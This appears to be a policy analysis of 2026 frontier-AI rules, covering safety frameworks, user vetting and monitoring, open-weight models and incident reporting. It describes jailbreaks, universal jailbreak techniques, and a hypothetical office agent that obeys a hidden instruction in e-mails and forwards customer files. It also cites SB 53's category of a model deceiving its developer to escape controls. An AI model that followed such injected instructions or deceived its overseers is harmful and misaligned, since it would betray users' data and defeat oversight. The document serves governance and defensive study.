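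The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three laws and finds that all are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places special duties on operators of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Act itself doesn't set a required level of resistance to attack or specify how to protect model weights.

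### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but by November 2026 no federal measure had overridden these three laws. The executive order he signed in December 2025 does not override state law, and any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would override state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two earlier attempts to do this through legislation had failed.

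In October, the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation, so it can't override a state statute. Later that month, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) found that Congress and the president were still far from agreeing on what the government's role should be.

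The main argument for a single federal law, that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different ones, is weaker than usual for the most capable models. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing, but the three laws cover nearly the same companies with nearly the same duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer can write one framework and adapt it slightly for each state. The risk to companies is that later states will add conflicting requirements.

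A court could still strike down a state law for interfering too much with interstate commerce. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, New York's law is more likely than California's to survive such a challenge because it applies only to models with a connection to New York.

### A model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Before release, its testers discover that a person with little training can use the model to find unknown flaws in a power company's software and write a program to exploit them.

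The company can't ignore this result under the Code, because cyber offence is one of the four risks it specifies and the model clearly lowers the barriers for attackers. The company compares the result with its risk tiers and leaves a margin in case safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't release the model as it is. It could train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers, or offer the riskiest functions only to vetted users. Outside evaluators and the company's own team would then attack the updated version to test the new safeguards.

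If testers find a jailbreak in two hours, the developer has to improve the safeguards or explain why the risk is acceptable. It might argue that its monitoring would detect an attacker within minutes, but it would need evidence. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft.

By release, the company normally sends the AI Office an unredacted report with the test results, a detailed justification for releasing the model, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval first, so a company that set its tiers too high could release the model and have to defend that decision afterwards.

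In California, a company must first decide whether a danger counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises the threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. An attack on a power grid could easily exceed that, but the law also limits the kinds of incident that count. Expert-level help from the model is enough for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, whereas a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out itself "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

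A model that helps a human hacker may therefore fall outside the definition. In the espionage campaign of 2025, humans chose the targets and approved the main escalations. A developer could argue that this was meaningful oversight, even though the people overseeing the model were the attackers. If the developer's framework covers help to human hackers anyway, the developer probably has to follow it, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require the framework to cover such help.

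If the model can run the attack alone, the company's framework must cover the risk. The company can still release the model if the framework only promises to "consider additional safeguards" and the company has done so, but not if the framework forbids release at this level of ability. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. The public would therefore learn something about the danger, although the company may remove details that would help attackers.

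### Do developers' own plans constrain them?

The best argument for letting developers write their own plans is that legislators don't know which safeguards will work. If a statute had prescribed one of the 12 published defences that researchers broke in 2025, companies might still have to install it for the months or years legislators would need to change the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, argues that governments risk entrenching ineffective rules if they regulate too early and allowing serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Some contributors have since joined AI companies, including a writer now at Anthropic and an adviser now at OpenAI,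 though the report calls for stronger scrutiny of the industry.

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. Before the law, a developer could usually ignore its own safety policy and suffer little more than embarrassment. Because the frameworks are public, researchers can compare them and employees can tell when managers ignore them.

Critics answer that companies can comply by making promises that are easy to keep. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest and that self-regulation isn't enough to ensure they do. For example, one developer might promise to have two outside teams attack every model for 200 hours each, and not to release it if either team finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Another might promise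 only "appropriate testing". If both stopped testing after 50 hours, the first would have broken its framework, while the second might have complied. SB 53 can therefore punish the more careful company and give both a reason to write vague frameworks.

SB 53 also lets a large developer change its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Competitors, journalists and legislators can then criticise the change, but the law does not require the new framework to be as strict as the old one. This allows a developer to replace a safeguard that has stopped working, but it also allows one that is behind schedule to loosen a test it would otherwise fail.

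The Code makes it harder for developers to be vague because it requires measurable tiers and a framework that is at least state of the art. The AI Office also receives the full framework, while the public may see only a summary. But a European developer still chooses its own tiers, so the Code's advantage depends heavily on whether officials are able and willing to challenge a tier that is too high.

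Audits could help if auditors are allowed to judge a developer's plan as well as compliance with it. California is considering mandatory audits too, but legislators are still learning what evaluators do and where they can go wrong, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say that one of the main choices the state still has to make is how detailed frameworks should be.

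California could use that choice to answer much of the critics' objection without prescribing any particular safeguard. It could require each framework to state the level of ability at which a model needs extra protection, the attacker budget that protection must withstand, and what the company will do if the protection fails. Developers could still choose between filters, refusal training and any better method invented later. But "appropriate testing" would no longer be enough, and an auditor or a court could tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

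## Controlling who can use a system and watching for abuse

A developer that can't make its safeguards withstand every expert attack can still limit who can use the system and cut off people it catches misusing it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reviews five ways developers try to keep non-state groups from using AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Filtering the training data and training the model further change the model itself. Evaluations before release help developers decide whether to release it and on what terms. Monitoring and access control operate while people are using the model.

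Monitoring and access control let a provider treat two people differently when they make the same request, which a content filter can't do reliably.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Banks must find out who their customers are before opening an account, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. An AI provider can do the same. It might ask everyone for an e-mail address and a payment card, and ask for a passport only from people who want riskier functions. If the customer is a business, the provider should also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls the company, because a front company can have valid papers.

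Identity checks make bans more effective. A banned user can return within minutes if opening an account requires only a new e-mail address, but getting another passport is much harder. However, the checks reveal little about a user's intentions. Someone with genuine documents can still commit a crime, and a thief can take over an honest customer's account.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls on governments to expand "risk-based" know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are concentrated where misuse would do the most damage. Providers would identify who is obtaining very large amounts of computing power or special access to high-risk capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. They would also watch for signs that someone has stolen an account, is evading the checks or is seriously misusing the system. Microsoft wants countries to agree on a common minimum so that malicious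 customers can't move to wherever the checks are weakest. As a large cloud provider, Microsoft would have to carry out many of these checks itself, but it can afford them more easily than a small competitor.

Vetted access goes further than know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as giving approved users or organisations access to more advanced systems, or to systems with fewer safeguards. A security firm might prove its identity, explain what it does and name the employees who need access. The provider then grants access only to those employees' accounts, and can withdraw it later.

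The EU AI Act has no general duty to verify users. Its Code of Practice mentions access for vetted users as one possible safeguard, but a developer may choose others. The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave the matter to each developer's framework.

### The American proposal for cloud customers

The United States came close to requiring companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would make American cloud providers run identification programmes for their foreign customers. It also covers the training of large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* adds that the duties to check, monitor and report would extend to foreign resellers of American cloud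 services.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. The department published it on 29 January 2024, and it was still a proposal in March 2025. It rests on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The other, from 2021, deals with malicious cyber activity and could still support customer checks.

Even if the department finalised the rule, it would leave large gaps. It would apply only to foreign customers, so it would miss American fraudsters. It would also apply only to people who rent computers, not those who subscribe to a chatbot, so it probably wouldn't have reached the spies who used Claude Code. It would mainly be useful against people who need a lot of hardware to train a model or run one themselves.

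### Staged and withheld release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattack programs by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, and that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The figure comes from Anthropic's own staff. Finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, but it gives defenders the chance to do so.

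Other staged releases are much shorter. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Partners can find obvious problems in 13 days, but that is too little time to repair a country's hospital software.

A developer can also withhold a model from the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. A pause on general release still allows limited access, as with Glasswing.

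*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies copy each other's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. This may happen, but the pause binds only Anthropic, which can end it at any time. No law sets a waiting period or requires a trial with defenders first. Amodei also considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so Anthropic will continue to hold unreleased models that thieves may want.

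### Usage limits, monitoring and bans

Usage limits cap how much an account can do in an hour or a day, which slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts to find a jailbreak. They work less well against an attacker who already has one, because heavy use is also normal among honest customers. AISI tests models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. A full test run used up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and cost roughly $85 on two of Anthropic's models, an amount many software companies spend on an ordinary day.

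*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises the same difficulty for cloud providers. It suggests that they could look for unusual patterns of computing, such as those produced when someone uses AI to search code for weaknesses, but that such work probably won't stand out from everything else on their servers.

Monitoring means tracking what an account does over time. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes a typical sequence. After a filter blocks several requests from one user, the provider marks the user as high-risk, then sends a warning, temporarily reduces the user's access or bans the account. The provider can also study blocked requests to find new jailbreaks and improve its filters.

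Monitoring can find a plan that no single request reveals. An attacker might ask for a harmless-looking network scanner on Monday and a password tester on Tuesday, using a different account each time. Connecting the accounts, as Anthropic did when investigating the 2025 espionage campaign, can expose the plan. But a provider sees only the activity on its own service, and an attacker can divide the work among several providers.

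Monitoring is already common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists monitoring end users among the measures its members use or are researching. It says companies that build products on its members' models may also need to monitor their users.

### Ninety-nine correct alarms and 10,000 false ones

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. The monitor catches 99 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones:

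Correct alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1 percent of the flagged accounts are malicious. In general, if π is the share of all accounts that are malicious, s the share of malicious accounts the monitor catches and f the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged account is malicious is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The base rate π is one in 100,000 here. Catching the last malicious account would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, because nearly all alarms come from honest users. For half the alarms to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate f a hundredfold, to about 0.001 percent.

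Changing the base rate may be easier. Suppose the provider limits its most dangerous cyber functions to 20,000 vetted accounts, but the vetting is so poor that 80 of the 100 attackers get through. The provider then runs the same monitor on only these accounts.

| | All accounts | Vetted accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts monitored | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious accounts among them | 100 | 80 |
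| Correct alarms | 99 | 79 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1% | 80% |

The 20 attackers who failed the vetting still have ordinary accounts but cannot use the dangerous functions. The 80 percent figure is optimistic, because the legitimate work of security professionals looks a lot like an attack. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of these professionals, it would raise about 200 false alarms, and only 28 percent of alarms would be correct. That is still far better than 1 percent, and one reviewer could check all the alarms in a couple of weeks.

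### Human review, automatic bans and reports to the police

Checking all 10,099 flagged accounts in the first example at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 95 percent of the real attackers and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the false alarms, they will confirm 94 attackers and 100 innocent people. A rule that only requires "human review" therefore doesn't guarantee a fair result. Specifying how much time and evidence reviewers get, and having a second person check the serious cases, would help.

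A provider that skipped the review and banned every flagged account would ban about 101 honest users for each attacker. This makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one attacker outweighs the harm of 101 wrongful bans. It may well do so if the attackers are trying to make a pathogen, but probably not if they are writing fake product reviews. Locking one dangerous function until somebody has looked at the case harms an honest user much less than closing an account their business depends on. Wrongly banned users also need a way to appeal to a person.

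A duty to report every alarm to the police would be even worse. Officers would receive about 10,000 reports on innocent people, some containing very private conversations, and could easily overlook the 99 that mattered. Penalties for failing to report would make this more likely, because a company would be safest if it reported everyone. A better duty would begin only after a human reviewer had found specific evidence of a serious crime. It would also protect companies that decide in good faith not to report, and provide a faster route for immediate threats to life.

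### China's duty to act on illegal use

In China, Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires providers to act when they discover someone using their service for illegal activities. They must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or ending the user's access, and they must keep records and report the case to the authorities. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

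The duty in Article 14 applies only when a provider "discovers" misuse, so on its own it would let a provider avoid the duty by not looking. But China's 2025 security standard calls for continuous monitoring of malicious inputs, which makes it harder for a provider to claim it didn't know. Article 14 also doesn't specify how certain a provider must be before it reports somebody, so a cautious company may pass on many false alarms.

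The reporting duty also covers all illegal activity. China's standard lists incitement to subvert state power among its 31 risks, so monitoring that detects fraud can also expose dissidents. A country adopting a similar duty could limit it to a short list of serious crimes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The EU AI Act has no general duty to report users to the police.

### Sharing signals between companies

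A group that one company bans can open an account with a competitor the same day. Companies can make this harder by warning each other about closed accounts, jailbreaks or malicious programs they have found. At present, each company largely decides for itself what to disclose, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national dependence on frontier AI, argues that defenders shouldn't have to rely on one firm's voluntary disclosure. It recommends secure channels for sharing attackers' methods and liability protection for developers who disclose them. Microsoft also wants protections for sharing vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signals. Neither the EU's Code nor the American state laws create a general duty for developers to warn each other about suspicious customers.

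Companies can share jailbreak methods more safely than lists of flagged accounts. If one company tells others about a new jailbreak, they can test their own systems without anyone losing an account. But if it shares its list of 10,099 flagged accounts and the others ban everyone on it, 10,000 innocent people lose access to the whole industry's systems because of one company's monitoring errors. A shared blacklist should therefore include only cases that a person has confirmed, and people should be able to find out they are on it and have mistakes corrected.

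### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, and a provider can't look for abuse without processing some of this. GovAI acknowledges that monitoring can compromise privacy. KYC makes the problem worse by attaching a real name to the conversation. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a 2024 analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which found KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy.

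The same paper describes one possible response, an automated system that keeps and inspects records only when a "high-precision" test indicates a particular kind of misuse. With such a system, employees would not read most users' messages. But high precision is very difficult to achieve when only one account in 100,000 is malicious, so the system would work best on a small number of dangerous functions. Legislators could also set a deadline for deleting records that revealed no misuse, and forbid companies from using identity documents for advertising.

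### Legitimate researchers

Strict vetting keeps out honest people who lack the right documents. A large security company can quickly produce contracts and references, but a student who finds flaws in free software may have only past work to show, and a biologist in a poor country may work at a university that an American provider has never heard of.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that researchers are often worse off without user verification. A provider that can't tell users apart has to either refuse everyone or help everyone, whereas one that verifies them can offer several levels of access. The argument is convincing but incomplete, because the paper leaves to future work the choice of verification methods and risk categories, which determines who gets access. A fair scheme would accept several kinds of proof, so that a researcher without an employer's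 letter could instead show a record of responsibly reported vulnerabilities. It would also explain refusals and decide quickly, because a defender who waits six weeks for access may get it too late to help stop an attack.

### Power in the hands of a few vendors

Vetted access lets a private company decide who may use some of the most powerful security tools. Anthropic chose which defenders got Mythos Preview, and a hospital outside Project Glasswing had to wait while others searched their own software for weaknesses. A vendor could also favour its own customers or cut off a foreign government. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that allied countries will need both access to such capabilities and independent control over them for their defence.

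The paper suggests structured schemes that give priority to national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders. Governments could go further and require vendors to publish their criteria for access and hear appeals. Microsoft, itself a vendor, accepts that some capabilities may become too consequential to leave to "unilateral private decision-making or control". But a government that approves users can exclude its critics. It would be safer for an independent body with published criteria to decide than for the government or the vendor to do so.

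Open-weight models are the most direct remedy for concentration, because nobody needs a vendor's permission to run one.

### Why these controls end when a developer releases the weights

All the measures so far depend on the provider's servers, so they don't work on someone who runs a downloaded model on another computer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the provider can't regain control, because anyone can pass on copies with the safeguards removed. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still check and monitor those customers, but any who object can switch to another host or buy the hardware to run the model themselves.

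AISI also describes benefits of open-weight models. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not to change or disappear. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, for example, may have no other way to use a capable model. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

Regulators face the objection that checks on closed models mostly inconvenience honest people, while attackers switch to open ones. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have made it pointless to debate limits on access to Mythos. This argument is weaker the further open models lag behind closed ones.

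| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a short analysis by Barry. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber capability. Mantell and Stewart compare this with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the higher estimate in October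 doesn't show that open models fell further behind after July.

Newer results point to a similar or shorter lag. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, published in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December.

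An attacker may need little effort or money to switch to an open model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, and none of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI found similar results with other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but asking again usually worked. AISI also estimated that a full run on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about half as much as with the comparable closed models.

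Restricting access therefore delays attackers, which helps if defenders use the time, though Uren is right that it can't keep a capability from attackers for good. The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave the Glasswing partners a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. A regulator could plan for such delays by giving operators of power grids and hospitals early access to each new model and setting a deadline for repairs.

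After a model's weights are released, some control remains over the other things an attacker needs. The largest open models require expensive hardware, which many people rent, so KYC checks at cloud companies could still cover some of these users. For biological weapons, an attacker also needs materials, and a laboratory supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether the buyer got the instructions from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Microsoft recommends stronger checks on customers and on the genetic sequences they order, and Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats measures across society as a necessary complement to technical safeguards.

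## Reporting incidents and repairing weaknesses after release

Tests before release can cover only attacks testers know about. The UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks in February 2026, so a developer that released a model in January could hardly have tested against it. Providers therefore need to keep looking for weaknesses as long as people use their products.

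An attack that works on one product can also work on others. When the organisers of the 2025 agent competition tried successful attacks on other models, many worked again, most often on models from the same developer. Suppose five companies sell office agents built on the same model, and one of them discovers a hidden sentence that makes its agent forward files to strangers. It can block the sentence in an afternoon and tell nobody, which leaves the other four exposed until they find the sentence themselves or an attacker uses it on them. Warning them would help competitors and reveal to customers that the first company's product had failed, so regulators can't rely on companies to do it voluntarily.

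### What companies must report, when and to whom

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Confidentiality rules bind the authorities |
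| EU: Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Authority of the country where it happened, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Confidentiality rules bind the authorities |
| California: SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Other government bodies; the public gets anonymised totals |
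| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the police or a similar agency in the 24-hour cases | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | National computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA | CSIRTs in other countries where the product is on sale |

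Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an incident is serious only if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which start when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because an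 intruder may still be active.

Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach under the Code. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention breaches, and the Code gives that definition priority if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a theft that hasn't yet harmed anybody is not a serious incident, although the Code's five-day deadline for reporting breaches suggests its drafters thought otherwise.

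artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report serious incidents, and the 2026 amendment didn't change that. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027 and August 2028, so the duty appears to have no systems to cover yet. When it does, providers will have to report an incident as soon as they establish a link between it and their system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*.

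California requires much more harm before a developer has to report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last requires no injury or damage, so a developer would not have to report the theft of even its most capable model if nobody was hurt.

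New York uses nearly the same list but a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which gives a company that investigates slowly more time to report. New York's wording is better because a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving obvious evidence unexamined.

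Of the five, the Cyber Resilience Act covers attacks on AI most directly, although it is the only one written for ordinary software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues note in *Get Ready* (2026) that companies had until then disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary schemes. Under the Act, companies must report a flaw that an attacker has used, even if nobody can yet prove harm.

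The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes three steps for manufacturers reporting an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure is available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file through a single platform.

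The reporting duty also applies to products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026), but manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the reporting deadline starts running when the manufacturer learns of a flaw, whether from an internal investigation, a customer's complaint or a newspaper article.

### An office agent that leaks customer files

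Suppose a software company sells an agent that staff install on their computers to answer e-mail and look up customer files. The agent runs on another developer's model, which has systemic risk. An attacker sends e-mails containing a hidden instruction, and the agent at 40 European businesses follows it and forwards customer files to the attacker. One business alerts the software company at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the company immediately tells the model developer and the other 39 businesses.

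| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Software company (early warning) | CSIRT and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Software company (full notification) | CSIRT and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Each of the 40 businesses | Its data protection authority | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Saturday | Model developer, if the breach is serious | AI Office | Code of Practice |
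| 14 days after a corrective measure is available | Software company (final report on the flaw) | CSIRT and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 60 days after resolving the incident | Model developer (final report) | AI Office | Code of Practice |

The leak probably also counts as a severe incident, since TechTarget includes events that compromise sensitive data in that category. If the agent ran only on a website, it might fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and then the two earliest reports would not be required.

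Article 73 wouldn't apply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones, and answering e-mail isn't on the Act's list of sensitive uses. California's law wouldn't apply either, nor would New York's if it were already in force. The software company hasn't trained a frontier model, nobody has been injured, and the stolen files would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage to approach these laws' definition of a catastrophe.

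By Saturday, the authorities could have 43 reports about one sentence in an e-mail: 40 from the businesses, two from the software company and one from the model developer. The EU has considered a single entry point for incident reports, but White & Case (2026) expects it to have limited impact because it would not cover some of the parallel duties. A shared form would still spare a small business from working out which facts to send to which office.

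The model developer's report also depends on somebody telling the developer about the incident. The Code requires developers to tell the companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents, but it can't make those companies use them. If the software company waited three weeks, the developer's five-day reporting period would normally start three weeks late. None of these reporting duties requires the software company to warn the makers of competing agents, who may need the information most. A CSIRT could warn them if it recognised that the weakness affected more than one product.

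### What companies can keep to themselves

The Cyber Resilience Act would have required no report if a researcher had found the hidden instruction and the software company had blocked it before any attacker used it. TechTarget lists vulnerabilities patched before exploitation among the exclusions. PromptArmor's demonstration against Antigravity involved no real victim, so a similar finding today wouldn't trigger a report unless attackers started using it. The universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 wouldn't trigger one either, unless someone shows that they led to harm.

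Failed attacks are even less visible. Someone may try 10,000 hidden instructions on one agent without success and then try the best of them on a weaker product. The first provider could have used its logs to warn the second, but no rule requires it to share them.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents, as safety research in other fields does. It also found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The Code defines a near miss in similar terms but calls for data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident.

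A duty to report every successful attack would be of little use, because the office receiving the reports would struggle to find the important ones. Participants in the 2025 agent competition made more than 62,000 successful attacks in about a month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

A workable rule could require providers to promptly report any attack that reliably defeats the safeguards on a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or theft of files by an agent, even if no one has been harmed. For other attacks, providers could send quarterly totals by type. Officials would then notice if hidden instructions in calendar invitations suddenly began to work on several companies' agents. Providers would also have to preserve evidence they now delete, which would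 add cost and mean storing more of their users' private data.

Companies may still fear that a report will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts this will hold in practice. The fear would matter more for near misses, because a company that keeps quiet about one is unlikely to be found out.

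### Why coordinated disclosure fits AI poorly

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the manufacturer privately and agree on a deadline, often about 90 days. The manufacturer repairs the code and distributes an update, and then the researchers publish their findings. Publication lets other engineers learn from the mistake and pressures reluctant manufacturers to act.

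The procedure assumes that a repair exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarises a July 2022 workshop, held by two American research centres, on whether this and similar practices could work for AI. A flaw in a machine-learning model usually comes from the interaction between the training data and the training method, so there is no faulty line of code to replace. Repairing it may require retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and may not work at all. The participants expected developers to leave systems with known weaknesses online more often than in conventional software, and to limit the damage instead of fixing the flaw.

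The maker of the office agent could disconnect it from customer files within an hour, which would stop the leak but also most of the agent's useful work. It could add a filter for the hidden sentence within a day, but an attacker could reword the sentence. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing file would protect against many rewordings but would interrupt staff all day. Only the model developer could retrain the model, and adaptive attacks have succeeded against models trained to resist prompt injection.

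None of these is a permanent fix, so it is hard to decide when to publish. If researchers publish once the filter is in place, readers can look for a rewording that gets through. If they wait for a complete solution, they may wait forever, and other companies won't learn that their agents have the same weakness. Publication can help attackers a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute broke one model in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public.

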